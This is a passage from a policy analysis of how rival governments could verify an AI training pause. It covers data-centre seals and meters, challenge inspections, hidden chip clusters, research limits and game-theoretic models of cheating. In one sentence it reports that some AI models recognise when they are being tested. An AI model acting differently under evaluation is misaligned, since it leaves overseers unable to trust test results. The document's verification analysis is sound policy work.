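Both sides have to trust the instruments. B will worry that A's meters spy on it, and A will worry that B has altered them. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, scan each device, and take apart a random sample. The owner could also physically limit how much data each device sends. This is easy for a power meter at a dark site, which needs to report only a few numbers an hour, but it is a serious engineering problem for a device that reads traffic between working chips.

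If a site has 400 cameras, seals and meters, and each gives one false alarm a year, A will receive about eight a week. Its officials may start to ignore alarms, or a nervous government may treat a false one as the start of a breakout. A could wait to respond until two different kinds of instrument in the same hall, such as a seal and a power meter, react within an hour of each other. Two false alarms would rarely coincide by chance, although a fire or a power cut could still set off both instruments. The parties also need to agree beforehand what happens when an instrument stops reporting. For example, inspectors might be allowed to enter if a camera sends nothing for more than 24 hours.

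### Challenge inspections and witnessed restarts

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to settle a suspicion. At a declared site, an instrument reading will usually prompt the suspicion, and the inspectors will know which hall they want to see. They can establish whether the seals are intact, whether the chips have power, and whether crews have brought in parts for a restart.

The speed of access matters. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an airport with regular international flights. Its challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is slower. Under that treaty, an inspection team gives at least 12 hours' notice before it arrives in the country, and the host may then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter, so access can take five days from notice.

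The ten-day detection delay in the earlier cases could easily occur. Suppose a meter reacts on the first day of B's restart, A spends two days asking for an explanation, the inspectors need five more to get in, and the two governments argue over the findings for another two. A then has evidence it accepts on day ten, 20 days before B's site is running. If B could restart in a day, the same procedure would be useless. Resident inspectors would avoid most of the delay, and there is precedent for them. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

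A right to inspect is of little use if the other side can refuse. In the MIRI draft, a council made up initially of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, and its decisions generally require consensus. Unless the detailed inspection rules make an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

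The trial restarts that inspectors would use to time B's return can also test the monitoring. They show A the order in which the seals, pumps, meters and network react, and how much warning each gives. The parties could also keep the date secret from the people who watch the instruments, to see how quickly they report a restart. If they take four days to report one that the meters registered within an hour, the detection delay is at least four days, and better meters won't shorten it.

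Inspectors can also use the trial to check the register, because the chips have power again and can report their identities. Afterwards, the inspectors have to repeat the shutdown checks and fit new seals, since their old record predates weeks of work at the site.

### When part of the site stays in service

Suppose B may keep serving customers but must not train new models. Electricity use, heat and network traffic are then all legitimate, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are calculating, which is much closer to what the owner wants to keep secret than whether they are running. Inspectors also have less time, because staff can switch a working chip from one job to another in minutes. A check that takes a week would reveal the violation after a week of training.

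The simplest remedy is to divide the site. B could serve its customers from one hall and keep the other nine off, each with its own power and cooling meters. If the working hall draws ten megawatts, a meter on the main supply with a 1 percent error could miss 100 kilowatts, enough to run about 100 chips. A meter on a hall that is off should read almost zero, so even a few running chips would show up.

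Dividing the site makes the dark halls easier to check but also quicker to restart, because the cooling plant is already running for the hall in service and trained staff are on duty. In the example of ten halls whose shared cooling plant took six days to start, B would save those six days. So the declared restart time has to change whenever the owner gets permission to keep something running.

Inside the working hall, the most promising limit is on the links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. If a training run spreads a model with a trillion weights across several such groups, they must exchange a two-byte correction for each weight after every step, which comes to two terabytes. Over a link that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, each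 exchange takes about 27 minutes, and a training run needs many steps. A group that answers customers by producing 100,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, uses only about one three-thousandth of the link's capacity.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which interconnect limits separated training from inference. Engineers have also built a prototype limiter. Inspectors don't need to read any code, which makes the limits attractive where secrecy is a concern. The limits are less effective against training methods that need less communication, including reinforcement learning split across loosely connected groups of chips.

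Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, reveal more. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes that each tap record every message's time and address information, along with a short digital fingerprint of its contents. The owner keeps the contents and declares what the chips were doing. Inspectors can later ask for particular messages and check that they match both the fingerprints and the declaration.

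Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables leaving the building would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. These taps record users' questions, the model's answers and the operators' instructions. Taps on the internal cables would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably record only random samples, because the chips exchange so much data. For a 100-megawatt site that cost, say, $4 billion, the internal taps would cost $8 million to $60 million. That is at most about nine days' revenue, since such a site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

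The components exist, and traders on the German stock exchange already use similar hardware, but Cankaya lists several unsolved problems. Copying the light in a fibre weakens the signal, and engineers don't yet know whether every link inside a data centre will work with a weaker signal. The short copper links inside racks are harder to tap, and equipment for them is at least a year from manufacture.

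Inspectors can also repeat a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. If 1 percent of the declared segments were false, repeating 300 segments would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one false one. Inspectors then subtract the chip-hours they have confirmed from the total available. Suppose 10,000 chips stay in service, providing 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the checks account for 95 percent of them. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours a month would take about seven years to add up to the amount used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. With 100,000 chips in service and the same share confirmed, it would take less than nine months.

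Even the smaller remainder is too large for some purposes. It amounts to 500 chips running day and night, and a capable model could do a lot of research on that many. Scher and colleagues thought this problem manageable in August 2025, because it wasn't obvious that models at the time could advance AI research much by themselves. Now that models speed up AI research, inspectors would also have to find out what the permitted models are working on.

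*Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training* treats it as an open question whether anyone could verify inference-only use at short notice, since nobody had demonstrated strict enough checks. As a fallback, the MIRI draft requires owners to power off their chips if its technical body can't be sufficiently sure that the chips are being used within the rules, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off.

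### Four designs for monitoring declared sites

The main proposals use many of the same tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. The designs below differ more in how much they let inspectors see and how much new technology they need.

| Design | What inspectors would see | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
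| MIRI's draft treaty | Declared clusters and how their owners use them | Access for inspectors, and power-off where checks fall short |
| Six layers, by Baker and colleagues | Records from chips and separate devices, plus evidence from staff and intelligence agencies | Several advances in hardware and software for the technical layers |
| Plan A's audited data centres | The work in licensed sites that hold nearly all chips | One to two years to prepare the monitoring technology |
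| Whole-lab inspection | Premises, code, messages and records of AI companies | Political agreement, according to its proposers |

MIRI's design is the only one of the eight in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that moves existing chips into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Moving the chips lets a limited number of inspectors cover a country. It also suits a pause with a known restart time, because each side needs to measure and test the other's sites, and a few large sites are easier to test than hundreds of small ones. The draft lets military and intelligence sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may see this as unfair.

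Baker and colleagues worry more about relying on any single method. Their six layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is supposed to provide separate evidence, so a fault in the taps would not affect what an engineer tells an interviewer. The three layers that depend on people could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers would be more precise, but if they require new chips, replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

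Plan A puts nearly all chips into licensed data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, calls them "whitesites" and says the United States and China would each send auditors to inspect the other's. The auditors would mainly check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment would show both governments what the chips were doing. Other auditors at the chip factories would track new chips to the sites.

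These data centres stay in use for most of the plan, because the two countries keep training models up to a ceiling that they raise together. Plan A therefore depends on the difficult kind of verification from the start. If the verification equipment took five years to develop instead of two, either the agreement would start without its main safeguard or the chips would have to stay off until the equipment was ready.

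Whole-lab inspection covers the companies as well as their machines. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose letting American and Chinese inspectors walk around the other country's leading AI companies and read, but not change, their internal messages, code, work records and data on chip use. They compare this access to that of a company's head of information security, but without the power to give orders. Inspectors could question employees, look first at the jobs that use the most computing, and use AI systems to search the records for anything that needs closer review.

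This design has an advantage for a pause that the other three mostly lack, because inspectors inside a company could learn how far a stopped training run had got, how well the staff had rehearsed a restart and whether anyone was still preparing the next model. These things affect both the restart time and the breakout time, but a meter on a shut-down building can't measure them.

All four designs apply only to the chips that inspectors monitor, a limit that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out for checks on chip use.

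### Whether human inspectors are enough today

Choussat and Khoja say that a slowdown needs no new technology. They point out that AI companies already keep detailed records of their experiments and often of their employees' screens, so letting inspectors see them could be simple. They think inspectors could check work records in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen the way American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads by hand at each other's bases.

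Harack and colleagues, by contrast, say rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today, though they expect five years of serious effort to change that. They propose installing purpose-built monitoring hardware and setting up a data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check confidential material without revealing it to anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise finds that the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of development.

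Much of the disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that. Choussat and Khoja are willing to open the companies to a rival government. The *Mechanisms* report connects the two positions by noting that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The main benefit of spending years developing that technology would therefore be privacy.

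Choussat and Khoja reply that there is little privacy left to protect. Employees move between companies, researchers publish their findings, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks, so a rival would probably obtain the important methods anyway. They have a point, but an inspector with full access gets an organised, up-to-date collection instead of the fragments a spy gets. The leading side would also give away more than it received. Every useful method the inspectors took home would shorten the rival's catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped. The leader might then refuse the inspections or restart early.

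The comparison with warheads is also weaker than it looks. Inspectors under the START treaties counted warheads, which the host could keep covered, but did not read their designs. Counting chips in a switched-off data hall is quite similar to this, but reading a company's code to check whether an experiment breaks the rules is not. Nobody has yet tried whole-lab inspection between rival states, so the claim that it would catch forbidden research depends on the argument that such work is hard to hide from people in the same building.

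For a full shutdown, the case for human inspectors is strong. They can live near the site and use existing equipment to count chips, seal switches and read meters. They don't need to see models or code, which avoids much of the dispute over confidential technology. The remaining confidentiality concerns are mainly about the site's size and weak points.

The technology for live sites is advancing but still at an early stage. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* described the company's pilot system for repeating declared work, which used network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. A rack holds dozens of chips, while a large data centre may hold 100,000. At the time, another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack monitoring equipment on working servers and publish the results, including the failures.

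The parties could use the two approaches in sequence, starting with every declared site completely off under human inspectors, then returning one hall at a time to customer service as the monitoring passed tests like Lucid's. Owners would then have a reason to pay for better instruments, since each hall returned to service would earn money again. The price of monitoring also matters to governments, because in Gan's model it limits how long a pause remains worth keeping. But each returned hall would also make the site quicker to restart, so A would have to agree to a new restart time before B switched the hall on.

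## Finding hidden chips and research that shortens the restart

Inspectors can seal every switch at a declared site and still misjudge how soon its owner could resume training. Suppose B stopped a training run that had 60 days left on 100,000 chips, and its site needs 30 days to restart. A expects no new model before day 90. During the pause, B's researchers find a training method that needs only a tenth of the computing. The rest of the run would now take six days after the 30-day restart, so B could have its model on day 36. If B also has 10,000 undeclared chips, it could finish the run on those in 60 days while A's meters at the sealed site read zero.

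With the old method, the hidden chips would have needed 600 days, so hidden chips and better methods are much more dangerous together than separately. Running a secretly kept copy of a finished model takes even less computing power, and a few hidden chips are enough.

New chips also shorten the restart, even if they are installed directly in declared sites. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of Plan A, which lets computing grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the acceleration would be 25 times as fast as the one the deal had prevented, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times. Progress that would have taken a year in the prevented acceleration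 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought adds that a violator could start using all the known but forbidden methods almost at once.

### Following the chips

The search for hidden capacity can start with the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three firms make the fast memory these chips need, one makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. They think that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Inspectors would then need only one successful search for hidden chips, at the start of the agreement.

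Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the chips, although Epoch wasn't looking for small sites.

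Sales records can also be false. Fortune (2026) describes US court records in which prosecutors cite messages about finding customers to act as a front company for Chinese buyers. American exporters must already trace the end users of their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement among resellers and distributors. Counting finished chips would also miss parts. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled processors and memory before US export controls took effect, and TSMC helped make over three million advanced processors for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of US rules.

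An audit would therefore have to compare several sets of records, such as factory output, shipments, sales and the serial numbers at declared sites. An error of just one percent in a count of 20.2 million chips would be 202,000 chips, twice as many as B's site holds.

### What satellites and electricity data reveal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two large sites in ordinary satellite photographs. One was a new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations. The steel frame seems to have been nearing completion only in August, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures". Pictures like these would help A check B's claims about when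 a new site could start work.

The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI has about 200,000 chips. The study identified three electrical substations and estimated from the newest one's size that it could supply about 150 megawatts, which the local utility's plans roughly confirmed. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts against a published capacity of 300. At a kilowatt per chip, the low and high estimates differ by 300,000 chips.

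Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15. A later satellite image, from October 2025, showed 12. Overhead images can evidently reveal when a company breaks a rule about large outdoor equipment.

Satellite photos can't show the chips or what the chips are doing. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centres or following a finished site's operations, because little changes outside once construction ends. The Federation already knew the locations of both sites it studied, so a government can't use its results to estimate how often a search would find an unknown one. Heat-sensing satellites might be better at detecting a restart. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can make out features 3.5 metres across, but the Federation leaves that kind of imagery to future research.

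Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four is a small sample, but the cooling equipment explains the result. The table gives sizes in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide using at least that much power |
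|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records offer a separate check, since AI chips tend to use a lot of power steadily, day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold stores use power the same way. Utilities would also have to hand over accurate records, and a cheating government could probably prevent that.

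The remaining way to find hidden chips or research is for someone to report them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI judges whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying the reward scheme of a US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Small sites are harder to find this way too, because they employ fewer people who might inform.

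If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 88 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a government that hides a building from satellites would also try to hide its electricity use.

### Plan A's missing 1.5 percent

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would find most of the others through chip companies' customer records. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

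The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, while the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. A missing 1.5 percent is just above that range, so it is closer to a bad case than to a central guess. The team's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and say they remain substantially uncertain.

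Even a tiny share of the world's chips could be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. Three million of them, or 1.5 percent, would be about 180 times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, about half the world's AI computing, or 100 million H100 equivalents, goes into AI research. If progress were proportional to computing, the three million in the hidden project would need 33 years to match one year of that research. But progress also depends on methods, because a project can copy those that others have already found and its own discoveries speed up later work. The estimate of a decade therefore depends heavily on how many good methods reach the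 hidden project.

Plan A is weak here because it requires companies to publish their AI research. Customers' conversations would stay private, but training methods would be open to everyone, including people running a secret site. To address this, the plan would let legal AI improve mainly through more computing, which a hidden project can't copy, and would steer research toward methods that work only at a very large scale. Forethought would instead hold computing fixed and improve the software slowly, but it accepts that software is more likely to leak.

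The timing of the deal may be a bigger problem. The plan assumes the deal starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and says covert projects would be much more worrying if it started after AI research had begun to speed itself up. Yet Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the deal in the scenario comes in 2029. If his estimate is right, the decade is probably too optimistic for a deal signed in 2029.

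The decade also can't be carried over to a pause in which all declared sites are off, because the hidden project in Plan A is chasing legal projects that keep improving, and in a full pause it would have nobody to chase. The AI Futures Project told a reader who wanted the world to dismantle its chip factories that 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't bring much strategic advantage under Plan A but might in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, a hidden project in that world might have made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The AI Futures Project called the outcome unclear either way.

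The reader thought the danger was smaller. He believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a secret project that couldn't buy replacements would run out of working chips. He also put the chance that spies would find it at over 70 percent. These are one person's guesses, but ageing chips would constrain a long secret project.

### The detection floor

The detection floor is the size of the smallest project that a search can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate it at roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. They think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), they conclude that a pause seems enforceable for as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 equivalents.

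This conclusion uses the figure for sites that nobody is hiding, which seems optimistic for an agreement between rivals. For B's site of 100,000 chips, the higher figure would mean that A can't completely rule out a second site of the same size that is already running. If that site existed, B's real restart time would be zero, whatever the trial restarts at the declared site had shown.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the numbers are rough. The lower figure is based on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The effect of deliberate concealment is largely unstudied.

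The floor matters more each year because better training methods and better chips are reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose it takes a million chips today, and the number halves every year. It would fall to 100,000 after a little over three years and to 10,000 after almost seven. If it fell to a third each year instead, it would reach those levels after about two and four years. Astral Codex Ten predicts that deals that don't rely on trust will become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few such machines.

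A project could also spread its training over several small sites, each below the floor. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods makes such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. Spreading the work out also requires more buildings, more equipment and more people who can keep quiet.

A cluster of chips below the floor may already be large enough to run finished models dangerously, although a hundred chips in a container couldn't serve a country's economy or run a large workforce of AI researchers.

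### Verifying limits on research

A lasting pause may have to limit research as well as chips to keep dangerous projects above the floor. Scher's paper examines how governments could verify such limits but leaves open which research they should forbid.

Small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements depend on scale, so anyone trying to reach the frontier would need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect.

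The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter, and he guesses, speculatively by his own account, that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. In the example where the dangerous number of chips fell to a third each year, it took about four years to fall from a million to 10,000. With research at a tenth of the speed, the same fall would take about 42 years, provided that research caused the whole decline and that progress slowed in proportion to effort.

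AI could undo this advantage. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips. Once models can do the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a good enough model, so banning human researchers from the work will no longer slow it much. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

His paper lists 28 measures, including whistleblowing, interviews and international search warrants. The table compares five that differ in how much they would expose.

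| Measure | What it could catch | What else it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects | Very little | Somebody has to know and be willing to talk |
| AI review of a company's code | Forbidden experiments at known companies | Little, if the reviewing AI reports only violations | Inspectors must be sure that it sees all the code and that nobody can fool it |
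| Review of training on monitored chips | Methods that nobody has declared | Training code | It misses work on hidden chips |
| Screening what people ask AI models to do | AI systems doing forbidden research | Users' private work | Users can disguise their requests |
| Monitoring researchers' computers | Secret work by known experts | Private messages and unrelated research | Researchers may work elsewhere |

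Reviewing large training runs looks especially useful for a pause. B might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want to use its big declared site to get the full benefit. If inspectors review the training code when that site restarts, they can see whether B is using a method that didn't exist at the shutdown. They could also test B's new models for improvements that its known chips and methods don't explain. Scher would treat a surprising test score only as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict a model's performance well, and some models recognise when someone is testing them.

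However, this check comes too late to give warning before the restart. To know in advance that B has found something, A would have to watch the researchers, which would be severely intrusive. Scher discusses monitored work computers, secure rooms without personal devices, sting operations and polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

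More access doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors might have settled whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also have spied. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. Daley expects a similar loop in AI verification, in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying, and critics then demand even more access.

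He proposes that monitoring should reveal the answer to a compliance question without revealing the secrets around it, and that the inspected side should be able to check exactly what information left the building. AI review of code could work this way if it reported only that a program broke a rule. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six limited verification tasks, which is far less than would be needed to protect a national laboratory against a rival state.

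Even with full access, inspectors would face hard judgements. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a training dataset that supposedly only makes its model smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, but standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with Indian officials, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The critic doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two.

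Inspections that the parties would tolerate can probably cover large experiments and known companies, but not every idea or small test. The parties would therefore have to assume that methods will keep improving, and re-estimate the breakout time every year or so. The September 2026 proposal calls for a new estimate after a leak.

People also disagree about whether researchers should publish what they find. The AI Futures Project worries that restricting publication, as some critics of Plan A want, would limit free speech and leave the public less able to judge the risks. One advantage of publishing is that A and B would learn of a faster method on the same day, so neither would gain a head start from it. But the people running a secret site would learn of it too, which would shorten the response window for everyone.

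## Testing whether a secret restart still pays

Even if A and B each know the other's restart time and would probably notice a restart, either might still decide to cheat. A known timetable may be enough to calm a government that would otherwise restart because it didn't know its rival's plans. It can also reduce the gain from restarting first, but that gain still depends on how far the violator gets before anyone responds and on what that progress is worth.

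### What a government does with the knowledge

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses how much of its research capability to give up for safety. Giving up more slows it down, but if the winner has neglected safety, a disaster may follow that hurts both states equally. The model also includes how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning.

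If the two states learn each other's capability and find that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to cut corners, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. On balance, the race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, between bitter rivals, making capabilities public makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness passes 6. At that level, on a scale where safety runs from 0 to 1, their formula gives a state with a performance lead of 0.1 a 65 percent chance of winning.

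They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was an honest demonstration of Soviet ability. It showed the United States that it had a close rival in space, so the Americans sped up and launched a satellite four months later.

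A declared and tested restart time should help with the missile problem, because A no longer has to imagine that B could restart in two days. It doesn't help with the Sputnik problem. If A and B stopped at the same level and both need thirty days to restart, they learn from the timetable that they are close, and whether that calms them depends on how much a few days' lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out agreements between the states, so their results apply to a pause only by analogy.

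### Four outcomes and their values

Gan models the gain from cheating more directly. Two countries, a leader and a follower, stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume. If inspectors find out within the response window, the other country restarts and the two race; otherwise, the violator achieves its breakout.

To compare these outcomes, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling what happens afterwards. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe, which destroys all of this value, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

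| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

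### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose A complies and B considers cheating. B gets 3.2 if inspectors miss the breakout and 1.0 if they find it in time, against 2.5 for staying honest. Cheating risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. B breaks even if its chance of escaping detection is 1.5/2.2, or about 68 percent, so inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of finding the breakout in time to remove B's expected gain from cheating.

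Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at a steady average rate of m per month. The chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires that chance to be no more than 1.5/2.2, which is the same as

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The number 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, the inspectors need a rate of 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to find a violation, but the 32 percent chance of finding it within the window is enough to deter B.

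Monitoring costs money, and in the model each country pays 27 times the monthly rate. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. Dividing the temptation by this affordable rate gives the shortest window in which the two countries can still deter a breakout at a price they will accept:

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the response window is shorter than that, the countries would need more monitoring than the pause is worth to them.

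The minimum is a low standard of safety, because if B cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent with a 12-month window, the inspectors would need a rate of ln(10)/12, or 0.192 a month, about three and a half times the rate either country will pay for. Even if the countries spent all they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. The pause would hold only if B's leaders weighed gains and losses roughly as Gan supposes. A leader who cared more about control, or who liked taking risks, might well cheat at those odds.

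These detection rates look far too low for a sealed data hall, where an electronic seal or a power meter reacts almost at once. They are more plausible for a hidden site that inspectors may never find.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's methods, with copying closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap narrows, so its later progress comes mostly from its own research.

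During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. A year into the pause, the follower could therefore do its own research at twice the original speed. If it cheated then, it would take less time to catch up than if it had cheated on the first day. The table shows how this affects the pause.

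| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that the pause requires.

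An inspector comparing the two countries' models would see no change over those 19 months, because the leader's advantage would stay the same. A monitoring standard that was adequate at the start can also become useless even if nobody relaxes it. Suppose the parties had agreed to find any violation within ten months. That would be soon enough if the follower secretly restarted on the first day, but if it restarted a year later, it would overtake the leader in 8.61 months, before the deadline for finding the violation.

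### Restart times on both sides

These dates assume that the leader can restart instantly. If it needs a month to restart, it must find out a month earlier, and cooperation fails after month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, cooperation fails after month 10.9. On these figures, a slow restart looks like a bad idea, because a two-month delay shortens the pause by eight months.

However, Gan applies the delay only to the country that responds. The violator starts its secret research at once, as it could if it had a hidden site already running. In a pause with known restart times, the violator would also have to wait for its capacity to restart. Gan doesn't cover this case, but the paper's figures allow a rough approximation.

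Suppose both countries need two months to restart, and inspectors are as likely to notice the preparations as the research itself. The follower gives the order in month d, begins research in month d + 2, and then needs the catch-up time for that month. As with the head start, the equal delays cancel out. In general,

response window = violator's restart time + catch-up time when its research begins − responder's restart time

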